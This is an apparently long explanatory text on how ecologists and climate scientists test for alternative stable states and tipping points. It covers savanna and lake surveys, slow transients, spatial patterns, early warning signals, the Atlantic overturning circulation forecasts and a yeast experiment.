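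They then tested whether this works in more realistic models, where temperature and rainfall affect tree growth, which determines tree cover. They tried 315 combinations of averages and spreads for temperature and rainfall. None gave more than two peaks, one for treeless land and one for forest. The savanna peak appeared only after they added a soil property whose distribution also had two peaks. A detailed vegetation model without fire also produced no savanna peak.

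Bathiany and colleagues therefore looked for such a condition in South America. In places with 1,600 to 2,200 millimetres of rain a year, they compared tree cover with temperature, rainfall seasonality, two kinds of radiation, soil depth and soil type. Soil depth had two peaks, but forest and savanna each grew on both shallow and deep soils. Sunlight had the closest link with tree cover, probably because forests are in cloudier regions. None of the six variables explained the two peaks in tree cover.

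This makes a purely environmental explanation less likely, but it does not establish two stable states. The six variables could still matter in combination. Fire could also produce the peaks without hysteresis if it kills most trees at intermediate levels of tree growth, where there is enough grass and a season dry enough to burn it. Tree cover would then respond steeply but reversibly to the climate. Bathiany and colleagues also used MODIS tree cover, so the trough would need no environmental explanation if the binning created it.

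Another research team, led by Higgins, found that savanna and forest could both persist in only small parts of Africa. Aleman, Buitenwerf and colleagues (2023) explain in a reply that the team estimated the climates that suit 11 plant types, then used two of those types, evergreen trees and tropical grasses, to predict where forest and savanna occur. A good prediction is weaker evidence against bistability than it seems, because a model fitted to where plants grow today can wrongly attribute to climate a boundary that resulted from history.

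A later review of the African evidence, *Reassessing the alternative ecosystem states proposition* by Higgins, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), found that published maps of the bistable zones contradict one another and that long-term observations and experiments are also inconclusive. It therefore concluded that the idea is sound in theory but not yet convincing in practice. The satellite surveys give a good reason to test for a second state, but managers cannot yet rely on the 60% threshold.

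### Shallow lakes

For lakes, researchers disagree about whether there are two peaks at all. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, analysed 902 lakes with an average depth of less than three metres, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the United States. They used 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains.

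Davidson and colleagues' test relies on averaging over several years. Weather and fish numbers make algae vary from one summer to the next, and averaging removes much of this variation. If nutrients determine the algae, averages over more years should lie closer to a single line. If lakes have two lasting states, averaging should instead separate two groups more clearly. They tracked three signs: how much of the variation a single line explained, whether the deviations from the line had two peaks, and whether chlorophyll itself had two peaks.

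They checked these signs on simulated lakes. In one simulation, all lakes followed the same line. In another, a third of the data came from lakes in one state, a third from lakes in the other, and a third from lakes that could be in both states at different times during the record. The three signs distinguished the two simulations once the averages covered several years.

The real lakes behaved like the simulation with one line. Chlorophyll had a single peak, and so did the deviations. Among the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in single years and 83% in the averages. In the full set of 902 lakes it explained only 44% in single years, but much of the difference between 44% and 83% comes from having different lakes, so the fair way to judge the effect of averaging is to compare 70% with 83%.

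The result is strong evidence against two widely separated levels of algae that persist across the whole range of nutrients. It is weaker evidence against what the theory predicts, which is two states within a limited range. In the main simulation with two states, both were possible at every nutrient level, and at one milligram of nitrogen per litre, lakes in one state had 40 micrograms of chlorophyll and lakes in the other had 170. Such a pattern is easier to detect than two states that overlap only in a narrow range. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis for intermediate nutrient levels and again saw no sign of two states, but only 27 lakes were left for the five-year averages, and nitrogen explained very little of the variation among them.

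Total phosphorus in the water is also partly a result of a lake's state, not strictly a driver of it, because it includes the phosphorus inside the algae and is affected by plants and sediment. Suppose two lakes receive the same nutrient load, but one is clear and the other murky. The murky lake will tend to have both more chlorophyll and more phosphorus in its water, so the two lakes could lie on the same line in a plot of chlorophyll against phosphorus. The survey tests whether lakes have two levels of algae at the same *concentration* of nutrients, so it could miss two states at the same *load*. However, advocates of alternative stable states have often stated their claim in terms of concentration, and the survey is a serious challenge to that version of the claim.

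Davidson and colleagues also point out that lakes that managers clear by removing fish usually become murky again within 5 to 10 years if nutrients stay high. In a conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer add that sediment from three shallow lakes records decades of gradual change before the plants disappeared. These observations follow lakes over time and don't depend on the shape of a histogram, so they help make up for the survey's weaknesses.

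### Telling a steep response from a fold

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, propose a framework for surveys that observe each site only once. It covers how to choose sites, which state variables to use, which environmental factors to measure, what counts as statistical evidence for alternative states, how to identify the drivers, and how to infer the mechanism. They still regard controlled experiments as the gold standard.

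The two disputes show why a survey has to deal with all six. The forest surveys had plenty of sites, but their state variable may have had false gaps. The lake survey measured algae directly, but the algae themselves changed the environmental factor. Better statistics on the same data would not have solved either problem.

The most useful extra evidence a survey can provide is finding both states at the same measured value of the driver, d. In the example with r = −0.05, sites at the two peaks have different values of d, −0.084 and 0.084. An ecologist who measures d to within 0.02 can tell that these sites do not share an environment. With r = 1, sites at −1 and 1 can both have d = 0, in which case more precise measurements would not reveal a difference between them in d.

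This works only if the ecologist has measured every condition that matters. Suppose d is the sum of a rainfall effect and a soil effect, and the survey records only rainfall. Two sites with the same rainfall can then be at −0.4 and 0.4 because their soils differ, even though each has only one stable state. Ruling out soil, as Staver and colleagues and Bathiany and colleagues tried to do, makes a second state more plausible, but some other unmeasured condition could still explain the difference.

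The discontinuity test from the previous section avoids most of this problem because it follows a single site, whose soil and topography stay largely the same. The last two columns of the table show how a system with two stable states follows different paths as the driver rises and falls. A system with just a steep response follows the same path both ways, but only if the driver changes slowly enough.

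Testing a steep response for a loop requires changing d especially slowly. For r = −0.05, x returns after a small push at a rate of 3x² + 0.05, and the response is steepest where this rate is smallest. Near x = 0, x takes about 20 units of time to make up roughly two-thirds of a small displacement, compared with about 2 near x = 0.4. If d rises from −0.1 to 0.1 over 330 units of time and then falls at the same speed, x crosses zero at about d = 0.008 on the way up and −0.008 on the way down. This false loop is about two-thirds as wide as the true loop for r = 0.1. Repeating the cycle more slowly distinguishes the two loops, because the false one keeps shrinking toward zero width while the true one never becomes narrower than 0.024.

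## Slow transients and spatial patterns that resemble or hide tipping

Even when the driver stays constant, a system may barely change for a long time in a condition that is not a stable state, and then leave it. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) calls this a *long transient* if the condition looks stable while it lasts and ends in a change much faster than the period before it. The paper's examples last from a few weeks to about a century. When plants, birds or fish lose part of their habitat, for instance, some species persist for 20 to 100 generations before they die out, so they would easily pass a test that requires persistence for one turnover.

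### The ghost of a vanished state

One kind of long transient occurs just past a fold. Close to an ordinary fold, a change of units reduces the dynamics to

dx/dt = m + x²

where m is the distance by which the driver has passed the fold. When m is negative, there is a stable state at x = −√|m| and a threshold at +√|m|. When m is positive, both are gone and x always increases, but near x = 0 its speed is only about m. The time x takes to get from a to b is

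[arctan(b/√m) − arctan(a/√m)]/√m

The arctangent runs from −π/2 to π/2, so the whole passage takes π/√m, which is 31 units of time at m = 0.01 and 314 at m = 0.0001. The system spends half that time between −√m and √m. At m = 0.0001, it takes 157 units to cover this distance of 0.02. Mathematicians call this slow region the *ghost* of the vanished state. According to *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008), the inverse square-root law holds for ordinary folds however many variables the system has.

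The cubic equation from the first section behaves the same way. At d = 0.5, x takes about 6 units of time to climb from −1 to 1, but at d = 0.386, just past the fold, it takes about 72. In the slower case, x moves only from −0.62 to −0.56 between times 10 and 50. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of ocean plankton in which oxygen stays within 10% of a stable level that no longer exists from about time 30 to time 300, before the oxygen and the plankton disappear.

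Van Geest, Coops and colleagues (2007), in *Long Transients Near the Ghost of a Stable State*, proposed a ghost to explain the behaviour of 70 lakes on the lower Rhine floodplain. In any one year, most lakes had either plenty of underwater plants or very few, which would look like two stable states in a survey. But the lakes switched often. Low river levels partly drained many of them in 1998 and 2003, and plants spread in the following summers. Plants dominated 63% of the lakes in 1999, 28% in 2003 and 54% in 2004. Between the dry years, some lakes lost their plants within a year, while others kept them for several years.

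In the team's model, the murky state is the only stable one for most of these lakes. A drought pushes a lake into the clear state, and the lake lingers there if conditions fall just short of making that state stable. Small lakes seem to be closer to having a stable clear state, which fits the finding that they kept their plants longer. Nutrient levels did not differ between the lakes that switched and those that did not, so nutrients probably don't explain why some lakes stayed clear longer. The slow return of fish could also have delayed the switch, although the river flooded almost every lake each winter and gave fish a way back in. The ghost is therefore a plausible explanation for the delay, but nobody has tested it directly in these lakes.

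### Saddles and slow variables

Koch and Nandan (2026) point out in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* that most long transients have a slow region that the system eventually leaves. To count as a ghost under their definition, the slow region must also originate from a nearby fold.

A system can also linger near a *saddle*, a resting point that attracts it along some directions and repels it along others. If the system arrives with a small displacement a in a repelling direction, and the displacement grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size of 1 after a time of ln(1/a)/λ. With λ = 0.1, this takes 46 time units if a is 0.01 and 69 if a is 0.001. Laboratory populations of flour beetles stayed at a nearly constant size for about 15 generations before large oscillations began, and Morozov and colleagues note that an accurate model of the beetles has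 a saddle. Random disturbances make very small values of a unlikely, which limits how long a system stays near a saddle. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) finds that ghosts describe long transients in noisy systems better than saddles do.

Slow variables, such as the stored nutrients that delayed the recovery of Holling's lakes, are a more familiar cause of slow transients. If a lake's sediment loses 5% of its phosphorus a year, it still holds 36% after 20 years. The lake would be much murkier than its current nutrient load suggests, and an observer might diagnose hysteresis even if the lake has only one stable state and is slowly returning to it.

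A slow variable inside the system can also cause a sudden shift while external conditions stay constant. Spruce budworms, insects that eat the foliage of fir trees, breed much faster than the trees regrow. In a model that Hastings, Abbott and colleagues cite, the insects stay scarce for many generations while the foliage recovers, and then an outbreak begins. An observer who recorded only the insects would see an abrupt change with no apparent cause.

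### Loops that come from lag

The previous section's false loop came from a system with a steep response, but any system that lags behind its driver will trace one. Consider

dx/dt = 0.02(d − x)

which has one stable state, x = d, and closes about two-thirds of any gap in 50 units of time. If d rises steadily at a speed v, x trails 50v below it. If d falls, x stays 50v above it. A plot of x against d then shows a loop 100v wide.

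The table compares this system with the cubic one, which has true hysteresis. In both, d rises from −2 to 2 and falls again at the same speed. The width of the loop is the difference between the two values of d at which x passes zero.

| Speed of the driver | Width with one stable state | Width with true hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
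| Limit of a very slow sweep | 0 | 0.77 |

At the highest speed, the false loop is slightly wider than the true one, so a single sweep is not enough to distinguish the two systems. Slower sweeps separate them, as in the previous section. Each tenfold reduction in speed makes the false loop about ten times narrower, whereas the true loop narrows only because d travels less far past the folds before x jumps. That extra distance is proportional to the speed to the power of two-thirds. This follows from a result in *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation* (2017), which puts the delay before the jump at 2.338 units of suitably rescaled time.

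Experimenters who change the driver in steps have to decide how long to wait at each one. *Finite-time scaling in local bifurcations* (2018) derives a recovery time of 1/(2√m) at a distance m from a fold on its stable side, which is 50 time units at m = 0.0001. If the driver then steps to the same distance past the fold, x moves only from −0.01 to about 0.009 in the next 150 units, or three recovery times. An experimenter who stopped there would record a stable state, although x would run away within another 90 units. The experimenter would then put the fold in the wrong place, and can make the same error at the other fold on the return sweep.

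The slow-sweep test has two limitations. Random shocks can carry a bistable system over the threshold before it reaches the fold, and a slower sweep gives them more time. Strong enough noise can make even a true hysteresis loop narrower than the distance between the folds, though the system should then jump back and forth between two levels. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in other systems, a fast driver can trigger the shift early instead of late. A shift that disappears in a slower sweep may then have been rate-induced tipping, which would still matter if the real driver changes fast.

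### Patterns that prevent a jump

A landscape may change smoothly as a whole even when small areas of it each have two stable states, so gradual change does not rule out alternative stable states.

In drylands, plants help close neighbours because soil under vegetation absorbs more rain, but they harm plants further away by drawing water from the surrounding soil. As the climate dries, an even cover of plants can therefore break up into spots or stripes before rainfall reaches the fold. Rietkerk and colleagues (2021) called this "Turing before tipping", after the mathematician Alan Turing, who explained how patterns can arise from substances that spread at different speeds.

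A small model shows why the difference in speed matters. Let p be a slight excess of plants over the even cover, q the resulting depletion of soil water, and s the position along a line:

dp/dt = p − 3q + ∂²p/∂s²

dq/dt = p − 2q + D·∂²q/∂s²

The last term in each equation describes spreading, and D says how much more readily depletion spreads than plants do. Without these terms, every small departure from the even cover fades. With them, a ripple of wavelength L grows if

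D·k⁴ + (2 − D)·k² + 1 < 0, where k = 2π/L

This is possible only if D exceeds about 7.5. At D = 10, ripples with wavelengths between about 8 and 16 grow, while shorter and longer ones fade. The plants collect in bands and draw water from the ground between them, so they can survive on rainfall too low to support an even cover.

If the climate keeps drying, the spacing of the bands can adjust in small steps. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) explains that these steps can replace the single large collapse that a model without space predicts. *Vegetation Patterning Can Both Impede and Trigger Critical Transitions* (2025) compares a savanna model with and without space. When the driver moved slowly past the fold, the version without space lost its trees and became grassland, while the spatial version kept its stripes of vegetation.

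Patterns have this effect only if the even cover becomes unstable before the fold and the patterns that replace it remain stable beyond the fold. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* therefore recommends checking each system separately. For systems in which the two instabilities occur at nearly the same value of the driver, *The evasion of tipping* (Staal and Doelman, 2025) derives a number, β, from the model's equations. If β is positive, the system can evade tipping.

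Even then, the escape may be only partial. According to *Mechanisms causing the transition between spatial pattern long transients*, a patterned dryland can still turn abruptly into bare soil after a slight further drop in rainfall, and may then need more rain to recover than it had when it collapsed. As that title implies, a pattern can also be a long transient, so stripes that survive for a while past the fold may not have escaped tipping. Patterning can also trigger a transition as well as impede one, according to the savanna paper's title. The evidence for evasion comes mainly from models, because researchers cannot easily move a whole landscape past a fold.

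### Moving fronts and uneven sites

A landscape can also change gradually because one state spreads into the other. Suppose every point along a line follows the cubic equation and also mixes with its neighbours:

∂x/∂t = d + x − x³ + ∂²x/∂s²

If part of the line is in the low state and part in the high state, the border between them moves at a speed of −3u/√2, where u is the unstable threshold. A positive speed means the high state advances. At d = 0, the threshold is zero and the border does not move. At d = 0.2, the threshold is −0.209 and the high state advances at 0.44 units of distance per unit of time.

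On a line 1,000 units long, the high state then takes about 2,260 time units to spread from one end to the other, although each point completes most of its switch in about seven. The average over the line rises steadily during the spread. The front slows near d = 0, and at d = 0.02 it takes more than 23,000 time units to cross the line. Morozov and colleagues give the general rule that such a transient lasts as long as the front takes to cross the area.

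Fronts between the two states can remove hysteresis from the landscape as a whole, even though each point would still have it in isolation. Once a front exists, the high state spreads when d is above zero and retreats when d is below zero. If d varies along the line, the front stops near the point where d is zero, and both states can persist side by side.

Differences between sites can make a regional shift gradual even if the sites don't interact. For example, many isolated lakes could follow the cubic equation, each with its own offset to d, where the offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. As the regional driver rises, 10% of the lakes have switched to the high state when it reaches 0, and 90% when it reaches 0.77, so the regional average climbs smoothly. But if the driver rises well beyond that range and then returns slowly to 0, 90% of the lakes are still in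 the high state. The region therefore has a large hysteresis loop, which can be seen in the average only if the driver is reversed.

In their 2026 review of tipping points, Hastings and colleagues warn of a related mistake. Sites along an environmental gradient tip one after another as conditions change, which looks like a chain reaction even if no site affects the next. Variation within a single site can also matter. In the lake model of Van Geest and colleagues, plants return everywhere at once if the depth is uniform, but they return to the shallows first if the depth varies. This more gradual return also changes the range of conditions over which the lake has two stable states.

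### How long and how large a test has to be

Observing a state for a fixed number of turnovers cannot rule out a ghost, because a ghost can last arbitrarily long if the driver is close enough to the fold. Experimenters can instead hold copies of the system at several values of the driver and record how long the suspected state lasts, T. Near a fold, T = π/√m, so 1/T² increases linearly with distance from the fold. If the state lasts 31 units in one copy and 16 in another, the second is about four times as far past the fold. Extending the line to 1/T² = 0 estimates where the fold lies, and the state should be stable on the other side. Noise makes this relationship harder to detect. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) notes that noise can shorten the stay near a ghost, or produce apparent long transients by moving a system between alternative states.

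When a system has a slow variable, how long a test must run depends on the slowest part of the system that responds to the change. In a lake, this may be the sediment rather than the plants or fish. An experimenter can shorten the test by changing the slow variable directly, for example by putting clean sediment into some experimental ponds and phosphorus-rich sediment into others. If ponds with the same inflow and sediment still settle into different states, stored phosphorus does not explain the difference.

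Where patterns may form, an experiment's result can depend on the size of the plot. In the dryland model with D = 10, a closed plot less than about 4 units wide is too narrow to fit even half of the shortest ripple that can grow. Its plants stay evenly spread, so the plot could collapse at a fold that the surrounding landscape would pass without a jump. A small-plot experiment can therefore correctly show local bistability and still give the wrong forecast for the region.

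Where fronts can move, a test has to include a border between the two states, but it can end before one state takes over the whole area. At d = 0.2, the front moves 22 units of distance in 50 units of time, enough to show which state is advancing, whereas isolated plots could remain unchanged indefinitely. Where conditions differ between sites, the survey has to cover the range of conditions and follow each site separately while the driver rises and falls, because many small jumps and a smooth response at every site can produce the same regional average.

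## What time series can show

A slow sweep of the driver can distinguish a fold from a steep response, but researchers can't run one on a system as large as an ocean. For such systems, they usually have a single record of the state variable over time, which they search for signs that the current state is losing stability. The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

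### Slowing down near a fold

Suppose a system returns to its stable state at a rate k while random shocks of strength s keep disturbing it. Over a short time dt, the return reduces the variance of the state by 2k·dt times its current value, and the shocks add s²·dt. The two effects balance when

variance = s²/(2k)

A displacement fades on average as exp(−kt), so the correlation between two observations a time t apart, called the *autocorrelation* at lag t, is also exp(−kt). When k falls, displacements fade more slowly and the autocorrelation rises.

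At a fold, k reaches zero. In the cubic equation from the first section, k = 3x² − 1, so it falls from 2 at d = 0 to 0.19 at d = 0.38. The variance grows more than tenfold while the low state moves only from −1 to −0.63. An observer could notice the change in the fluctuations without knowing the equation or where the fold lies.

Variance and autocorrelation can also rise without any change in k. If the shocks become 41% stronger, the variance doubles. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the strength of the shocks, so analysts usually want to see both rise. But autocorrelation also rises if each shock starts to last longer.

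### Slowing down without a second state

In the earlier steep system with one stable state, dx/dt = d − 0.05x − x³, the return rate falls from 1.84 to 0.05 as d rises from −0.5 to 0.

| System | Driver d | Return rate k | Variance, in multiples of s² | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Two stable states | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two stable states | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2.63 | 0.83 |
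| One stable state | −0.5 | 1.84 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| One stable state | −0.084 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| One stable state | 0 | 0.05 | 10.00 | 0.95 |

The system with one stable state gives the stronger warning, even though the other is almost at its fold. If d keeps rising past zero, k recovers and x continues smoothly upward. Someone whose record ended at d = 0 would have good reason to expect a collapse.

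Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, found the same problem in standard ecological models. In one of them, plants with biomass V grow toward a ceiling K while animals graze on them with intensity c:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

As grazing increases, the plants collapse at a fold if K = 10, decline steeply but continuously if K = 5.2, and decline gradually if K = 2. In simulations with 200 observations at each level of grazing, variability and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply when K = 2. They also rose in a model where grazing gradually drove the plants extinct, and in another where a predator and its prey began to oscillate.

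Kéfi and colleagues concluded that slowing down indicates growing sensitivity to disturbance, whatever kind of change follows. A manager may still find that useful. The average state can help narrow down the cause of the slowing, since it falls toward zero before a gradual extinction but often changes little before a fold.

The theory can also miss a transition. Fang and colleagues explain that it assumes small disturbances around an equilibrium and a slowly changing driver, so it fails when a random shock or a fast driver tips the system. The return rate depends only on the shape of the valley floor around the current state, so it doesn't measure how far away the ridge is or whether another valley lies beyond it.

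### Records chosen because they contain a shift

Researchers have often tested warning signals on past events, such as the ends of glacial periods. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that choosing such records creates false alarms. They simulated populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was approaching a fold, but some collapsed by chance.

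They took 266 of the collapsed populations and examined 500 observations leading up to each collapse. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window half as long as the record, then measured the trend in each with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Upward trends were more common in these populations than in a random sample of all the simulated ones.

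A population that collapses by chance needs an unlikely run of losses to reach the threshold. Several moves in the same direction look like high autocorrelation, and the excursion increases the variance in the last windows before the collapse. A warning based on these signs should not count as correct, even though the population did collapse, because the stable state was still pulling the population back at the time of the warning and a collapse was unlikely.

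The title refers to the courtroom mistake of treating evidence as proof of guilt because it would rarely point to an innocent person. In a large city, such evidence can still point to several innocent people. Similarly, a large archive of stable systems will contain some that shifted by chance. Experimenters can avoid this selection bias by deciding in advance which system to push and keeping the results from every replicate.

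### Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment to push a whole lake towards a regime shift by adding predatory fish. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated Peter Lake in Michigan, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The team added 12 adult bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. A neighbouring lake, which had the same weather and was already dominated by bass, served as a reference.

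The bass bred in 2009 and produced about 1,280 young by late August. The small fish formed shoals, probably in response to predators, and their numbers fell. By mid-August 2010 they were about as scarce as in the reference lake. Zooplankton and chlorophyll had also reached similar levels in the two lakes.

Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes, and the team calculated most of the signals from daily values over the preceding 28 days. Slow fluctuations became stronger relative to fast ones in late 2008. In July 2009, the estimated return rate was close to zero and the autocorrelation close to one. Variance stayed high for most of 2009 and early 2010 and at times was much higher than in the reference lake.

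The team reported that the signals came more than a year before the food web finished changing. Any lead time before the change began was much shorter. By July 2009 the lake had received two of the three additions, and the young bass that would later eat the small fish appeared that summer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the transition was already under way and that they had not tested whether prompt intervention could reverse it.

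The team also did not test for two stable states under the same conditions. They followed the lake as it changed but did not set up copies of it or reverse a driver. Bass breed in the lake, so they are part of its state, and the team added them in a series of pulses. The plankton oscillated during the transition, as the team had expected, and oscillations can raise variance and autocorrelation without a fold. A statistical test rejected linear dynamics in Peter Lake but not in the reference lake. That fits a shift between stable states, but many nonlinear systems have only one stable state.

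The later record cannot show that the new state would have lasted unaided, because the team added 32 more bass in 2011 to stop a harsh winter from undoing the change. The lake's earlier history is more informative. After experiments removed many of its bass, small fish dominated for 17 years, from 1991 until 2008, well beyond a bass's lifespan of roughly ten years. Researchers look for this pattern in a non-recovery test, although this was not a controlled test.

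### Fitting models with one and two stable states

A more direct approach is to fit two models to the same record, one with a single stable state and one with two, and compare them. A *threshold autoregression* predicts each observation from the one before it, using one straight line below a cutoff and another above it. With a cutoff of zero, the lines could be

x(t+1) = −0.5 + 0.5·x(t) below the cutoff

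x(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.5·x(t) above it

The first line has its resting point at −1 and the second at 1. These points lie on their own lines' sides of the cutoff, so the model has two stable states. If the first line is 0.2 + 0.8·x(t) instead, its resting point is also at 1. A system that starts below zero then crosses the cutoff and settles at 1, the only stable state. Finding two different lines is therefore not enough to show two stable states, and the analyst also has to check where each line's resting point lies.

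Another method reconstructs the landscape of valleys and ridges from the share of time the system spends at each value of x. If the driver and the strength of the shocks are constant, the height of the landscape is

V(x) = −(s²/2)·ln p(x)

where p is the long-run density of x. If the system is 20 times as common at the peaks as in the trough between them, the ridge stands 1.5s² above the valleys. The record must be long enough for the system to have crossed the ridge many times. A driver that changed halfway through can create a second valley, and so can shocks that are strongest in the middle, as in the earlier example of two peaks caused by noise.

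Analysts can handle uneven shocks by estimating the average speed and the strength of the shocks, s, separately at each x. The standard error of the average speed is s/√T, where T is the total time the system spent near that x. With s = 0.3, an error of 0.05 requires 36 units of time. More frequent sampling does not reduce this error. The system also spends the least time near the threshold, where the analyst most needs to know which way it moves.

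Whichever models are compared, analysts need to check whether the better fit could be due to chance. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the record is under each fitted model. Ordinary significance tables don't work for threshold models because they don't account for the search for the cutoff that splits the data best. If the system has only one regime, the cutoff is meaningless, but searching for the best one still raises the chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Neighbouring cutoffs give similar results, so searching across them raises the false positive rate by less than the same number of independent tests would.

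Simulation solves this problem. The analyst generates several hundred records from the fitted one-state model, each as long as the real one, and fits both models to every record. The share of simulated records whose likelihood ratio is at least as large as the real record's is the probability of a false positive. Repeating the procedure with records generated from the two-state model shows how often the method would miss a real second state.

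### How often the methods err

In a second 2012 paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings measured such errors using 500 simulated records per model. They compared a stable system with one approaching a fold, rather than one stable state with two, but their work still shows how little one can learn from a short record. They fitted the models to a simulated population under increasing pressure, a laboratory population of *Daphnia* that experimenters drove toward a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation.

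| Record | Observations | Approaching folds detected, at 5% false alarms: rising variance | The same: likelihood ratio | False alarms, at 90% detection: rising variance | The same: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| *Daphnia* | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For *Daphnia* and the ice core, rising variance did no better than chance at detecting an approaching fold. The likelihood ratio did much better, but with 16 observations it still missed two-thirds of the approaching folds. The test conditions were favourable, because the simulated records came from the same models that the method assumes.

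Trends also inflate the measured variance. A steady rise of R within a window adds R²/12, so a rise of about 3.5 standard deviations doubles the variance. Analysts therefore subtract the trend first, but the result can depend on how they do it. Successive windows also share most of their data, so significance tables for Kendall's τ, which assume independent values, exaggerate the evidence. One of the simulated stable systems had a τ of 0.7 for autocorrelation by chance.

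*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives formulas that put the relative standard error of the variance at about √(2/(kT)), where T is the length of the window and 1/k is the return time. A window 50 times as long as the return time gives an error of 20%. As k falls, the same window covers fewer return times and the estimate becomes less precise. Hastings and colleagues note that many warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have.

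### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. It has two stable states in many climate models, and a collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. Scientists have monitored its strength continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.

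Around 1970, the variance and autocorrelation of this record, measured in 50-year windows, left the range expected of a stable circulation. To estimate when the circulation would collapse, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that it was approaching an ordinary fold and that the driver had been moving toward the fold at a constant speed since some unknown date. Their preprint of April 2023 gave 2057 as the most likely year, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128. According to Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, the version they published that July gave a range from 2025 to 2095.

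A made-up example shows how sensitive such a date is to errors in k. Near an ordinary fold, k² falls in a straight line if the driver changes at a constant rate. Suppose k falls from 2.0 to 1.4 per year over 50 years. Then k² falls from 4 to 1.96 and reaches zero 48 years later. If k actually fell to 1.2, k² would reach zero after 28 years, and if k fell only to 1.6, after 89 years. An estimate of k = 1.4 from a 50-year window has a standard error of about 0.24, so neither value could be ruled out.

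The estimated time to tipping also depends on the type of instability. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that in several simple models the circulation loses stability through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation before it reaches the fold. In that case k itself falls linearly, and the same decline from 2.0 to 1.4 would reach zero only after another 117 years.

The forecast has also been corrected and challenged. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, reported two coding errors in the file that produced the estimates, and the journal published their *Author Correction* (2025) the following August. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, reject the dating method itself, as the title indicates. They object to predicting when a collapse will happen but leave open whether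 one will.

Researchers can test the signals on collapses they deliberately cause in climate models. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to the ocean in a detailed model and obtained up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The real temperature record is less than a third as long as that monitoring period. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the statistical signals before a simulated collapse depended on which stretch of time they analysed. They prefer a physical indicator, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, and conclude from it that the real circulation is heading toward tipping.

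*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports other evidence of declining stability, with slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models match the observed signal only at warming beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, which the study takes as a sign that the models make the circulation too stable. In contrast, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* cites recent work on mechanisms that should stabilize the circulation. It also notes that none of the models in the latest major assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel lowered its confidence in that finding.

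Even unmistakable slowing down wouldn't show which state the circulation would move to. Lohmann describes models in which it can stop in one part of the northern Atlantic and continue in another, so there may be several alternative states. Greenhouse gases are also rising quickly compared with the pace of the deep ocean, so a simulated collapse may be a long transient or a case of rate-induced tipping. The usual theory of slowing down covers neither. Earthquake forecasters can check their methods against many past earthquakes, but forecasters of an Atlantic collapse have no earlier one caused by human emissions to check theirs against.

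## Laboratory demonstrations

Experimenters can check a forecast by making dozens of identical microbe populations collapse within a week, whereas nobody can repeatedly collapse the Atlantic circulation. They can also choose an organism whose feedback they already understand and hold the driver at any chosen value. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) did this with budding yeast and located both the unstable threshold and the fold by experiment.

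### Yeast that share their sugar

Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell can also feed on sugar released by its neighbours. Sparse cells have few neighbours and grow slowly. Each cell's growth rate is about 40% higher at intermediate densities, but falls at high densities because the cells compete for food. The growth of the whole population therefore shows an Allee effect, which is necessary for a threshold.

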